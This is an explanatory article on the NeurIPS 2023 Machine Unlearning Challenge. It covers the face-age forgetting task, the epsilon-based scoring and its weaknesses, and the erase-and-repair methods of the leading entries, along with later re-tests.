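# The NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge and its findings report

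## What was the challenge, and what did entrants have to do?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training examples no longer influence it, with less computation than training the model again. The computer scientists Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. Early work mostly addressed a legal problem (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*). The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", and a person may invoke it after a company has trained a model on their data. The company can easily delete the person's entry from a database, but it has no simple way to delete the entry's effect on the model, because training adjusts millions of numerical weights little by little in response to all the examples together.

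In autumn 2023, researchers at Google and several universities posed this problem in a public competition, the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge. (NeurIPS is one of the largest yearly conferences on machine learning.) In their scenario, a developer has trained a model to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people ask the developer to delete their photographs. Entrants had to write a program that quickly removed the influence of those photographs from the trained model without making it much worse for everyone else. The organisers analysed the results the following June in a findings report, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues' *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024).

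### What counts as forgetting

The forget set is the photographs to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training photographs. The developer trained the original model on both sets. A retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and an unlearned model is the result of applying an unlearning method to the original model.

Retraining without the deleted photographs is the ideal, because anything the new model can still do with them was learned from other pictures. But even one training run of a large model is expensive, and a service with many users would receive deletion requests repeatedly, each requiring another run. An unlearning method instead starts from the original model and makes a small adjustment intended to produce the same result.

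Training involves chance. The initial weights and the order of the training examples are random, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. To give "the same result" as retraining, unlearning therefore has to match a distribution of models. Unlearning is exact if its results follow the same distribution as retraining, and approximate if they only come close. *Machine Unlearning*, a slide deck on the competition by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, presents this as a guessing game in which an auditor receives a model and has to say whether it came from retraining or unlearning. If the unlearning is exact, the auditor can do no better than chance.

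Cao and Yang required a perfect match, according to the short history in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026). For neural networks, the only known way to achieve this is to retrain at least part of the system. A developer can split the training data into portions, train a separate sub-model on each and combine their predictions. Deleting examples then means retraining only the sub-models whose portions contained them. But Triantafillou and colleagues point out in the findings report that if the forget set includes examples from every portion, this takes as much computation as retraining from scratch. Such combined models can also be less accurate. The competition dealt only with approximate unlearning.

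Another option is differential privacy, a family of training techniques that limit how much any one example can affect a model. If a single photograph barely affects the model, deleting it requires almost no work. Triantafillou and colleagues object in their slides that the standard method for training a network this way reduces its accuracy, and they hope unlearning will offer a better trade-off.

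A model that has forgotten a photograph can still predict the person's age correctly. An age predictor retrained without the deleted faces will get many of them right because it has learned from thousands of others. Unlearning should remove the extra knowledge that came from training on those particular pictures, which may be close to nothing for a typical example but can be large for an odd one. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a picture of a cat labelled "chair", where a model will give that answer only if the picture was in its training data.

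Researchers look for such traces with a membership inference attack, a test that guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. The organisers included a simple one in the challenge's starting kit, a notebook. A model's loss (a measure of how far its output is from the right answer) tends to be lower on examples it trained on, so the attack fits a simple classifier to distinguish losses on forget-set images from losses on images outside the training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the attack was right 57.9% of the time against the original model and 50.2% against a retrained one, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. After brief unlearning, it was right 51.2% of the time. This is weak evidence that the unlearning worked, because the attack was barely better than guessing even on the original model. The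 organisers told entrants that they would score submissions by another method.

The word "unlearning" has since come to cover other goals, such as stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions, and researchers now disagree about what it should mean. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely listed forget set, with retraining as the standard of comparison. Triantafillou and colleagues call this task "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour when the forget set contains only samples of it. The challenge asked entrants to remove listed photographs, whichever name is used for that task.

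### Organisers, aims and dates

Fabian Pedregosa and Eleni Triantafillou, research scientists at Google, announced the challenge on 29 June 2023. The other organisers came from Google, the universities of Warwick, Barcelona, Montreal and Paris-Saclay, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and ChaLearn, an organisation that runs machine-learning competitions. The organisers wrote in the NeurIPS conference programme (2023) that, to their knowledge, this was the first competition on unlearning.

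The organisers wanted to standardise evaluation and to draw in new ideas by opening the problem to everyone. In *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*, Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023) complained that methods could not be compared directly because some researchers measured forgetting by a model's accuracy on the forget set, others by its distance from a retrained model, and others by the error rate of membership inference attacks.

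The contest was due to run from mid-July to mid-September on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, but it didn't open until 11 September. The findings report gives the end date as 30 November, but Triantafillou (2023), in *Competition launched!*, told entrants that submissions would close on 27 November, and the competition's official website also gives 27 November.

### The age predictor

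The organisers used photographs from CASIA-SURF, a collection of face images that two of them, Jun Wan and Sergio Escalera, had helped build for testing whether face-recognition systems can spot fake faces. Each image in the competition was labelled with one of ten age groups. The original model was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network with 18 layers, which the organisers trained for 30 epochs (passes through the training data). It classified 98.98% of the training images and 96.43% of the test images correctly.

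About 2% of the training data went into the forget set. The organisers divided the data by person, so that all of someone's photographs were in the same set. If half of a person's pictures had stayed in the retain set, even a retrained model would have learned from that person's face.

The first age group was by far the most common, so the organisers gave mistakes on rare groups more weight during training. The retain set had the same uneven mix as the full training data. The forget set was even more uneven, with images from only the first two age groups and the great majority from the first. Because the model was also trained on many other faces from that group, the forget set's photographs probably left only faint traces, more often slightly higher confidence than a different answer. The makeup of the forget set also means that the competition did not test what happens when most people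 in a rare group request deletion.

### The rules

Entrants uploaded code, whereas most Kaggle contests have them download a dataset and upload predictions. Each entry was a function that took the original model, the retain set, the forget set and a validation set of held-out images, and returned an altered model. Kaggle ran the function on its own machines. Entrants could not download the face images, the original model or the retrained models, so they needed substitutes to experiment on their own computers.

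Entrants also did not know exactly how the organisers would grade them. The rules document, *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (NeurIPS Unlearning Competition, 2023), explained that the score multiplies a measure of forgetting by two accuracy ratios. The organisers withheld the attacks they would use and the formula that turned a model's output into a single number, because they feared that entrants would build methods to suit the test. One prize winner, toshi_k (2024), listed other obstacles in a talk titled *Kaggleで賞金200万円ゲットした話* (roughly, "How I won two million yen in prizes on Kaggle"): the organisers had not published the code that trained the original model, the starting kit used CIFAR-10 where the contest used faces, and a file of class weights supplied with the task lowered the score of anyone who used it.

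Every entry had to run 512 times within eight hours, which leaves about 56 seconds a run. Triantafillou explained on the competition's mailing list that all the runs used the same division of the data, and so the same forget set, because the repetition served to estimate the distribution of unlearned models. The organisers compared these 512 models with 512 retrained ones. To save computing time, all the unlearned models started from the same original model. An unlearning method with no randomness of its own would therefore have produced 512 near-copies, while the retrained models varied. The eighth-placed team, Ahn, Lee and colleagues, concluded in *NeurIPS 2023 Competition* that a method needed a suitable amount of randomness to score well.

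The NeurIPS Unlearning Competition rules document set the time limit at "about 20%" of the time that retraining takes, and the findings report repeats the figure. The organisers reasoned that unlearning will always forget less perfectly than retraining, so it has to be much faster to be worth having. The slides by Triantafillou and colleagues, which Pedregosa presented, put the limit at 10%. However, the same slides report that the winners first managed six epochs in the time allowed, which is a fifth of the original model's 30 and so fits the higher figure better. This is only a rough check, since epochs can differ in length. If the limit was 56 seconds, retraining this model took roughly five to ten minutes, depending on which percentage is right. The contest therefore used a model that was quick to retrain to imitate a situation in which retraining takes far more computation.

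Entrants could not change how the original model was trained, although a developer who expects deletion requests might well prepare for them during training. They could see their scores on a public leaderboard while the contest ran. For the final ranking, the organisers split the data into new retain and forget sets and ran the entries again, so that a method that happened to suit the first forget set would lose its advantage.

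### The baseline and the turnout

The organisers gave entrants a simple fine-tuning baseline to beat, which trains the original model for one more epoch only on the retain set, at a low learning rate (0.001). It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when training continues on other data. The starting kit included a version that trained for five epochs, with an initial learning rate a hundred times higher. On CIFAR-10, that version lowered test accuracy from 88.3% to 84.0%, and the organisers wrote that they did not expect it to work very well by most measures.

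According to toshi_k, adding a second epoch to the one-epoch version made its contest score worse.

The challenge drew 5,161 registrations, according to slides by Triantafillou and colleagues, even though Kaggle awarded no medals or ranking points for it. One user had predicted the day after the launch that this would drastically cut participation. In total, 1,338 people from 72 countries submitted entries. For 500 of them, including 44 who finished in the top 100, it was their first Kaggle competition. Sources differ slightly on the number of teams. The findings report gives 1,121 teams and 1,923 submissions in its main text but "nearly 1,200" teams in its abstract, and Ahn and colleagues give 1,188.

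toshi_k, whose team came fifth, lists prizes totalling $50,000 for the top seven places: $10,000 for first, $9,000 for second, $8,000 for third, $7,000 for fourth, $6,000 for fifth, and $5,000 each for sixth and seventh. The Euclid Team, which came sixth, also mentions seven winners on its page, *machine unlearning*.

Before the launch, the organisers worried about two "nightmare scenarios", as Pedregosa's slides call them. The first was that the problem would be too hard for anyone to beat the baseline, as had happened in other competitions. In the end, roughly 40% of the leaderboard scored above it. The other 60% or so did no better than the baseline, a method that ignores the forget set and that any team could have submitted unchanged from the starting notebook.

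The second fear was that someone would find a "backdoor" in the scoring and win without unlearning anything. The secrecy about the attacks and the fresh division of the data were meant to make this harder, but they could not rule it out, because entrants could still see on the public leaderboard which changes raised their score. Sebastian Oleszko, who finished fourth, tuned his method on those public scores. If the score measures forgetting poorly, the leading entries may have become good at passing the test without removing the influence of the photographs.

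## How was forgetting measured, and how far can the score be trusted?

The organisers scored entries by how hard it was to tell their models from retrained ones. They took the underlying definition largely from work on differential privacy. It compares the distribution of retrained models with that of unlearned ones. Let R be any collection of possible models. A method achieves (epsilon, delta)-unlearning if, for every choice of R,

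Pr[a retrained model falls in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[an unlearned model falls in R] + δ,

and the inequality also holds with "retrained" and "unlearned" swapped.

Epsilon (ε) limits how many times more likely an outcome can be under one distribution than under the other. The limit is about 1.65 times at an epsilon of 0.5 and about 7.4 times at an epsilon of 2. Delta (δ) is a small amount of probability exempt from this limit. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact. The organisers fixed delta at a small value and compared methods by epsilon alone.

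The competition's definition of unlearning is based on earlier ones that require the limit to hold for any dataset and forget set, including those an adversary picks. The NeurIPS Unlearning Competition rules document drops that requirement and applies the limit to only one dataset and one forget set. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that the method will meet the limit for the next group of people who ask for deletion.

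### From error rates to points

A theorem from differential privacy makes it possible to estimate epsilon by experiment. Suppose an auditor uses some rule to decide whether a model is retrained or unlearned. The rule has two error rates: the share of retrained models it labels "unlearned" (call it a) and the share of unlearned models it labels "retrained" (call it b). If epsilon and delta are small, no rule can make both error rates small at once. The error rates of an actual rule therefore give an estimate:

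ε = the larger of ln((1 − δ − a) / b) and ln((1 − δ − b) / a).

The competition's auditor was a program with 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models. Comparing millions of weights directly would have been impractical, so the program ran each forget-set photograph through all 1,024 models and recorded each model's confidence, p, in the correct age group. It then rescaled p with the logit function, ln(p / (1 − p)), which makes the distribution look more like a bell curve.

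The program then ran many simple attacks on the two sets of 512 numbers. A single-threshold attack assigns values above a cut-off to one distribution and values below it to the other. A double-threshold attack assigns the values between two cut-offs to whichever distribution has the sharper peak. Triantafillou and colleagues found the second kind necessary because one distribution sometimes formed a narrow peak inside the other, and no single cut-off separates those well. For each photograph, the program kept the attack with the largest epsilon, because unlearning has to withstand the strongest attack.

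If the strongest attack on a photograph has error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, and delta is 0, the two candidates for epsilon are ln(0.9 / 0.3) = ln 3 = 1.10 and ln(0.7 / 0.1) = ln 7 = 1.95. The photograph's epsilon is the larger value, 1.95.

A photograph scores 1 if its epsilon is below 0.5, 0.5 if it is from 0.5 to 1.0, 0.25 from 1.0 to 1.5, and so on, halving at each step of 0.5. The photograph in the example scores 0.125. The formula printed in the findings report, taken literally, would give it 0.25, because it sets the top score at 2. But the same passage numbers the steps from 1, which fits a top score of 1, and the rules document lists the scores starting at 1.

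The scale has 13 steps, ending at an epsilon of 6.5. With 512 models of each kind, the highest possible finite estimate is ln 511, or about 6.24, which occurs when an attack errs once in each direction. If an attack never errs, the program sets epsilon to infinity and the photograph scores zero.

Forgetting quality, F, is the average number of points per example in the forget set. The final score is F multiplied by two ratios: the unlearned models' accuracy divided by the retrained models' accuracy on the retain set, and the same ratio on the test set. If a method is 95% as accurate as retraining on both sets, its final score is about 10% lower than its F.

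### What a score of 0.1 means

Scores were low on this scale. Ahn and colleagues, who competed as team Forget, report 0.0464 for the fine-tuning baseline, averages of 0.0939 and 0.0929 for their two final algorithms, and 0.1024 for their best single result. These figures most likely come from Kaggle's public leaderboard, since entrants could not themselves score their methods on the face images.

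If every photograph had the same epsilon and accuracy were unharmed, the baseline's score would correspond to an epsilon of roughly 2.5, and a score of 0.1 to roughly 2. Lowering epsilon by about 0.5 would therefore double the baseline's score. An attack with equal false positive and false negative rates would be right about 92% of the time at an epsilon of 2.5 and about 88% at an epsilon of 2. But an attack that detects very few unlearned models can produce a similar epsilon. If it correctly picks out 10 of the 512 unlearned models and wrongly picks one retrained model, epsilon is ln 10, or about 2.3.

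Even perfect unlearning would probably score below 1. The program chooses its cut-offs on the same models it then uses to count errors, so chance differences lower the score, and even two batches of retrained models would have some of these differences. Triantafillou and colleagues measured this effect by choosing cut-offs on one set of models and counting errors on a fresh set. F rose somewhat, and the order of the methods stayed the same. The score is therefore more useful for ranking methods than for measuring how much of the photographs' influence is gone.

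Crude forgetting does score poorly. Team Forget also tried gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set. It scored 0.0001, because a model that is unusually bad at particular photographs is as easy to recognise as one that is unusually good at them.

### What the score can miss

The theorem covers every possible rule, but the program tried only rules with one or two cut-offs on a single number. A low estimate shows that those attacks failed, but a better attack might succeed. The organisers left out rules with three or more cut-offs because such rules might fit accidents of the sample. They also treated each photograph separately, although an attack that combined all of a person's photographs could detect a pattern too faint to see in any one.

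The attacks also did not examine the model's weights or intermediate layers. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) argues that tests of a model's outputs often miss information that remains in its intermediate layers. Triantafillou and colleagues cite earlier research in which access to the weights did not always improve an attack. That is a reason to expect modest gains from such access, but it is not evidence about the challenge entries.

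The program also discarded any attack with exactly one error rate of zero, because the organisers attributed such results to having too few models. This could exclude an attack that catches 70% of unlearned models and never mislabels a retrained one. But a neighbouring cut-off with a single mistake would usually be kept and would still give an epsilon of about 5.9, so the effect on the score is usually small.

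Averaging the scores also hides how unevenly a method forgets. A method that leaves every photograph with an epsilon between 0.5 and 1.0 has an F of 0.5, and so does one that forgets half the photographs almost perfectly and leaves the other half completely exposed. Near the top of the leaderboard, an F of 0.1 could in principle mean that one photograph in ten received the maximum score and the rest received zero. A good average is little comfort to someone who asked for deletion if their own picture is still exposed, and some photographs stayed easy to detect under every method tested.

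The organisers considered scoring each method by the photograph it forgot least well. They decided against it because the score would be too pessimistic and because many methods look alike in the worst case even when they treat the other photographs very differently. Their decision makes sense for picking a winner, but a privacy regulator would have more reason to look at the worst case.

### Starting from one model or from many

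The definition includes randomness from both training the original model and unlearning. A faithful test would therefore involve training many original models and applying unlearning to each. For the findings report, Triantafillou and colleagues compared four ways of running the test, which differ in how many models they reuse. They generally used 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models for each estimate of F, and made 20 estimates to see how much F varied.

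| Setup | Original models | Retrained models | Total training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: new models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 | 40,960 |
| Bootstrap: repeated draws from a fixed pool | 8,192 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Reuse-N-N: the same originals and retrained models each time | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Reuse-N-1: one original model | 1 | 1,024 | 1,025 |
| The competition: Reuse-N-1 with a single, smaller estimate | 1 | 512 | 513 |

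The first three setups gave similar values of F and the same ranking. Reuse-N-1, which needs the least compute and was used to decide the prizes, gave the winning method, Fanchuan, a lower F than the others did. Fanchuan adds no random noise of its own, which lowers its F when every run starts from the same original model. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that an unlucky choice of original model could lower it further. Fanchuan still won, but the rankings of less random methods below it are in doubt.

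Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, explain why repeating the unlearning 512 times doesn't solve this. Suppose a researcher trains I original models, unlearns each J times and averages some measure of success. The variance of that average is

(variance due to training + variance due to unlearning / J) / I.

A larger J shrinks only the second term. With one original model, repeating the unlearning does not reduce the variance due to training.

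Lanyon and colleagues used 75 original models with ten unlearning runs on each, and found that the training term was usually the larger. The extreme case was Selective Synaptic Dampening, which has no randomness of its own. Estimating its accuracy on the forget set with a 95% confidence interval one percentage point wide would take about 7,000 original models on average. The experiments removed whole classes of images and measured accuracy instead of F, so the figures don't transfer to the challenge, but the formula applies to any average of this kind.

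Team Forget, one of the entrants, ran into the same problem. Its method resets some layers of the network to random values and then retrains them. The team compared choosing the layers at random on each run with using Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's predictions depend on particular weights, to target the most important layers. Fisher information scored 0.0486, worse than both random choice (0.0617) and fine-tuning alone (0.0496). Ahn and colleagues explain that it selected the same layers every time, so the 512 models varied too little.

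The score rewarded randomness as well as forgetting, and to some extent it was meant to. Retrained models vary, so an unlearned model that always gives the same confidence is recognisable. Reuse-N-1 also roughly simulates the position of an outsider who has a copy of the original model. But because there was only one original, entrants had to create variety that, under the definition, would have come partly from differences between originals. A method could gain points by adding a suitable amount of noise without removing anything more. When team Forget added noise to the training images, a moderate amount raised the score from 0.0617 to 0.0653, but a larger amount lowered it to 0.0591.

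The ablation does not distinguish between the two explanations, because the two versions differed both in which layers they reset and in how much that choice varied. Resetting one fixed random set of layers in all 512 runs would have separated them. In the findings report, team Forget's method still had one of the two highest values of F when each run used a different original model, so its result did not depend on all runs sharing one original model.

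### Simpler measures and stronger attacks

Most researchers have used the accuracy gap, which takes much less computation. It is the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. The retrained models classified 85.6% of the forget-set photographs correctly and the fine-tuning baseline 93.6%, a gap of eight percentage points. Triantafillou and colleagues call this the "lowest" gap, but they must mean the largest, because a small gap is good and they write in the same sentence that the baseline did poorly on both measures.

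The baseline does badly on both measures, but they otherwise agree on little. Several methods had similar accuracy gaps but very different values of F. This can happen because a method can match the retrained models' overall accuracy while getting different photographs right, or while getting the same ones right with a level of confidence that distinguishes it from the retrained models.

Triantafillou and colleagues also tried a simple membership inference attack like the one in the starting kit. For each method, they compared the attack's success on 500 retrained models and 500 unlearned models. The leading entries appeared to beat the baseline and to rank differently than they did under F, but the confidence intervals were too wide for a firm conclusion.

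*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this kind of attack is too weak to rely on. The group, which includes two of the challenge's organisers, trained 256 ResNet-18 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. They ran each unlearning method on every model with 40 different forget sets of 200 images, which produced 10,240 unlearned models per method. They then compared a weak attack, which uses one classifier for all images, with a strong attack, which uses a separate decision rule for each image. For each image, the strong attack fitted one bell curve to the outputs of 128 models that had unlearned it and another to the outputs of 128 models that had never trained on it. It then classified a new model by which curve better explained that model's output.

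Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 85% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods were applied, the weak attack's accuracy fell below 60%, which suggests that unlearning nearly succeeded, but the strong attack's accuracy stayed above 70%. In terms of advantage over guessing, the weak attack understated the remaining exposure by a factor of two to three. The two attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so a weak attack that takes little compute may be enough for choosing between methods, even when it is useless for certifying one.

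The challenge's score also builds a separate attack for each photograph, so it avoids this weakness. But Hayes and colleagues also found that unlearning made some forget-set images easier to detect than before. Under the two best methods, it increased the exposure of more than half of the images that nobody had asked to remove. On the retain set, the challenge tested only whether models stayed accurate, so an entry could have made other people's photographs easier to detect without lowering its score.

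### When correctly retrained models fail

Recent criticism says tests can also make the opposite error, reporting a failure to forget where there is none. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) describes one cause in common membership inference attacks. An attack without examples of how models behave after training on a given image tends to mistake any image the model classifies confidently for a training image.

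Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, found a problem with using retrained models as the comparison. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, chose ten images to forget, and retrained without them, either with a different batch size (the number of images per training step) or with half as many steps. Neither retrained version could remember the ten images, yet most of the tests for any difference rejected both versions every time. A more tolerant test, which allowed an epsilon of 0.1, still rejected the half-length version every time and the version with a different batch size 40% of the time.

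The challenge's score is more forgiving because it awards points by degree and gives full marks up to an epsilon of 0.5, but the same objection applies. An entry that resets some layers and trains for a few more epochs will differ from a model trained for 30 epochs in ways unrelated to the deleted photographs. Some of the high epsilons may reflect those differences, in which case the low scores overstate how much the models remember. The limited attacks lead the scores to understate it, and nobody can tell from the score which error is larger.

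Ribero and colleagues propose testing instead whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. Both correctly retrained versions passed this test every time. Of four simple unlearning methods, only training on random labels for the forget set passed. Fine-tuning, pruning and Selective Synaptic Dampening failed every time, although the researchers caution that they used simplified versions. The new test removes the false alarms but is less strict, because a model can be closer to the retrained model than to the original and still carry clear traces of the deleted images.

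*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) objects to scores in general because some researchers design methods specifically to minimise a given score, and a good result is then little evidence of how the model behaves otherwise. It calls for a formal definition of unlearning based on indistinguishability. The challenge started from such a definition but had to turn it into a score to rank more than a thousand teams. Researchers still use that score. *When unlearning is free* (2025) applied it to models unlearned with and without low-influence examples and found no discernible difference in forgetting quality.

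### The cost of checking

Scoring one entry could take up to eight hours, while an unlearning method saves a few minutes each time it replaces retraining. If retraining the age predictor took five to ten minutes, as the time limit implies, the organisers could have retrained it 48 to 96 times in those eight hours. At that speed, training the 512 retrained models used for comparison would have taken roughly another 43 to 85 hours. *Evaluation code for the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning competition* stores these models so that later runs can reuse them. The Full setup's 40,960 training runs would take between 3,400 and 6,800 hours at the same speed.

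No one could feasibly retrain a large language model from scratch hundreds of times to check a deletion. Hayes and colleagues tested their strong attack on PaLM 2, a Google language model, but only by removing examples from a final round of training on 1,300 short texts, which was small enough to repeat 40 times. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) offers the SWAP test, which approximates the paper's measure with less computation, and suggests that developers judge their methods in small-scale experiments.

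Triantafillou and colleagues accept that approximate unlearning loses its purpose if each use requires a check that takes more computation than retraining. A developer could test a method thoroughly once, then use it for many later deletions without repeating the test. That works only if the method does as well on new forget sets as on the one tested, which the challenge's definition of unlearning does not guarantee.

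## What did the leading methods do, and what did they cost in accuracy?

Nearly all the leading entries damaged the original model and then briefly trained it again, steps that Triantafillou and colleagues call the erase phase and the repair phase. The erase phase changes weights or outputs to remove what the model learned from the forget set. This lowers the model's accuracy generally, because the same weights also hold what it learned from other faces. The repair phase restores accuracy by training on the retain set, which also erases some of what the model learned from the forget set, through catastrophic forgetting.

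### The four highest-placed entries

The winning team, Fanchuan, first went through the forget set once, training the model to give every age group the same probability for each photograph. For each of eight rounds, it then trained the model to make its outputs for forget-set photographs unlike those for randomly chosen retain-set photographs, and followed this with an ordinary epoch on the retain set. According to the slides by Triantafillou and colleagues, the team fitted in eight epochs instead of six by roughly quadrupling the number of images in each training step. A retrained model would not give every age group the same probability for an ordinary face, so the method relies on the retain-set epochs to restore normal predictions.

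Kookmin, a team from Kookmin University in Seoul, chose which weights to reset using their gradients. A weight's gradient shows how a small change to it would affect the model's error. The team computed gradients for the forget set and for an equally large random sample of the retain set, and subtracted one from the other. It then re-initialised (reset to random values) the 30% of convolutional weights with the smallest difference. Convolutional weights detect visual patterns. The team reasoned that if training on either set would change a weight in the same direction, later training on the retain set will preserve what the weight stores about the forget set. But the difference is also small when neither set affects the weight much, so some of the reset weights probably held little worth erasing. The repair phase was five epochs of training on the retain set. The learning rate rose from 0.00033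 to 0.001 over the first three epochs and fell back over the last two, and the team trained the convolutional weights it had not reset at a tenth of that rate.

Seif Eddine Achour, who came third, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to all the convolutional weights and trained on the retain set for three epochs. He then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 and trained for one more epoch. He also made the training steps larger when a batch contained many pictures from the most common age group, counting each of those as 1 and every other picture as 0.05. This suited the challenge because most of the forget set came from that group.

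Sebastian Oleszko re-initialised far more of the network, resetting the 99% of weights closest to zero. He then trained the model on the retain set for 3.2 epochs to predict the right age group and to be about as confident as the original model on the same picture. Mistakes on rare age groups counted for more. He found that this training restored most of the accuracy.

### The other four, and the unused forget set

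| Entry | Erase phase | Repair phase |
|---|---|---|
| toshi_k and marvelworld (5th) | In about half the runs, transpose every convolutional filter (swap its rows and columns); no separate erase phase in the others | Retrain after transposing; in the other runs, fine-tune with made-up labels that imitate a retrained model's mistakes on the forget set |
| Amnesiacs (6th) | Reset the first and last layers | Three epochs copying the original model's predictions on validation images, then three on the retain set |
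| Sun (7th) | Reset the last layer, then repeatedly add noise to nine randomly chosen layers | Train the noisy layers after each round, then the whole network |
| Forget (8th) | Repeatedly reset randomly chosen layers | After each reset, copy the original model's outputs on noisy retain-set images |

The Amnesiacs chose the first and last layers after a CIFAR-10 experiment in which those layers differed most between models trained on all the data and models trained on a subset. The fifth-placed team's two methods scored 0.072 and 0.071 separately on the public leaderboard, and a mixture of 246 models from one and 266 from the other scored 0.079 in the final ranking. The final ranking used a different division of the data, so these scores don't show whether mixing the methods helped.

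Five of the eight entries (Seif, Sebastian, Amnesiacs, Sun and Forget) never used the forget set, so their only information about which photographs to remove was that those photographs were missing from the retain set. These methods amount to a shortened retraining that starts from a damaged copy of the trained model instead of from random weights.

Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025) explain in *CoUn* why this can work. A retrained model classifies a forgotten image by its resemblance to the remaining ones. For example, a network trained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10 still labelled 97.4% of the removed truck pictures "truck". Changing how a model represents the retain set therefore also changes how it treats the forget set. Their method trains only on the retain set, which is useful when the deleted data is no longer available. They warn that it is hard to change the weights by the right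 amount, because too much change destroys useful knowledge and too little leaves traces of the forget set.

### The re-test against published methods

For the findings report, Triantafillou and colleagues ran seven of the entries again on a fresh division of the data, with many original models instead of one. They left out the fifth-placed entry because they could not reproduce it. They compared the seven with the fine-tuning baseline and five published methods:

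- NegGrad+ trains the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set at the same time.
- SCRUB moves the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set.
- Random Label trains on the forget set with random labels, then on the retain set with the correct ones.
- SalUn is a version of Random Label that changes only the weights most important to the forget set.
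- L1 Sparse fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero.

Several entries beat the published methods on both F and the final score.

Entrants had spent up to eleven weeks adjusting their methods to raise this score, which the organisers acknowledge gave them a strong advantage over the published methods. The organisers tried to offset this by using the same score to choose the published methods' settings. For most of these methods, they tested three values for each of three settings, or 27 combinations. They estimated the final score of each combination ten times and kept the one with the best average. This gave them more reliable feedback than entrants got from the leaderboard.

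That reply addresses only part of the objection. Tuning can find the best settings for SCRUB but cannot change its design, whereas entrants could redesign their methods whenever they scored poorly. The published methods may also have been designed for other measures, such as the accuracy gap. The re-test is good evidence that the best entries do better on this score, but weaker evidence that they would do better on others.

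### Forgetting against accuracy

Sebastian's method had the highest F, but its score fell the most when the organisers multiplied F by the accuracy ratios. The organisers think a large loss is perhaps to be expected when a method resets 99% of the weights. SCRUB had high accuracy on both the retain set and the test set but a low F. Kookmin and Seif kept their accuracy better on the retain set than on the test set, which suggests that a few epochs of repair restored the model's answers for pictures it was training on more than its ability to judge new faces. Forget's method kept its accuracy better on the test set than on the retain set.

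The final score penalizes such losses only lightly. A method that doubled F by lowering every photograph's epsilon by 0.5 would score higher even if its accuracy on both sets fell to 71% of the retrained models', because 0.71 × 0.71 is just over a half. Few companies would accept an age predictor that much less accurate, so a developer who cares about accuracy might rank the entries differently.

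### Photographs that no method forgot

Some photographs were hard to unlearn under all twelve methods that the organisers compared in this way, with an epsilon near the maximum of about 6. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) found that examples are harder to unlearn if the model represents them much like examples in the retain set, or if it has memorised them instead of learning a general rule that covers them.

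Results in *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a comparison of 23 methods, fit the second cause. The study used Fanchuan's method to remove the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on which the original model had the lowest loss and, separately, the 1,000 on which it had the highest. The unlearned model's accuracy was 6.8 percentage points above a retrained model's on the low-loss images and 23 points above on the high-loss images, which a model is more likely to have memorised. The larger gap means that more of the high-loss images' influence remained, although Li and colleagues describe them as easier to unlearn because unlearning lowered accuracy on them further.

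If an attack still identifies an image after unlearning, the model hasn't necessarily retained information about it. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 methods on ten original models each. Under 13 of the methods, a simple membership inference attack identified some images from CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, all ten times. However, the attack also identified 10% of the forget set all ten times on models retrained without those images. The challenge's score is less open to this error because it compares each photograph's results with those of retrained models.

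In the organisers' re-test, different methods also failed on different photographs. The hardest photographs for Sebastian and Forget, the two best methods at forgetting, were largely different, and very few photographs had an epsilon above 4 under Forget. Combining the two methods might therefore work better than using either alone.

The organisers tried simple combinations by replacing the repair phases of Kookmin and Fanchuan with Seif's, keeping the average learning rate the same. Kookmin's results improved slightly, while Fanchuan's became worse and more variable. The organisers suspect Fanchuan is less stable because it keeps switching between erasing and repairing. They did not adjust any other settings after the swap, so better combinations may exist.

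### Moving to other data

A method is more useful if it works on a new dataset without a long search for settings. The organisers tested for this on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. They cut it to 30,400 images, the size of the face dataset, and again kept each person's images together. They ran the methods first with the settings from the face data, and then after light tuning, trying three values for each of three settings.

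Sebastian's method was by far the best with its original settings. Only some of the other entries beat the published methods, and after light tuning Random Label overtook several entries. The organisers found no good settings for Fanchuan, but they varied only its three learning rates. They also had to drop Seif's adjustment for the most common age group, because he had written it for exactly ten classes. They say thorough tuning might change the ranking.

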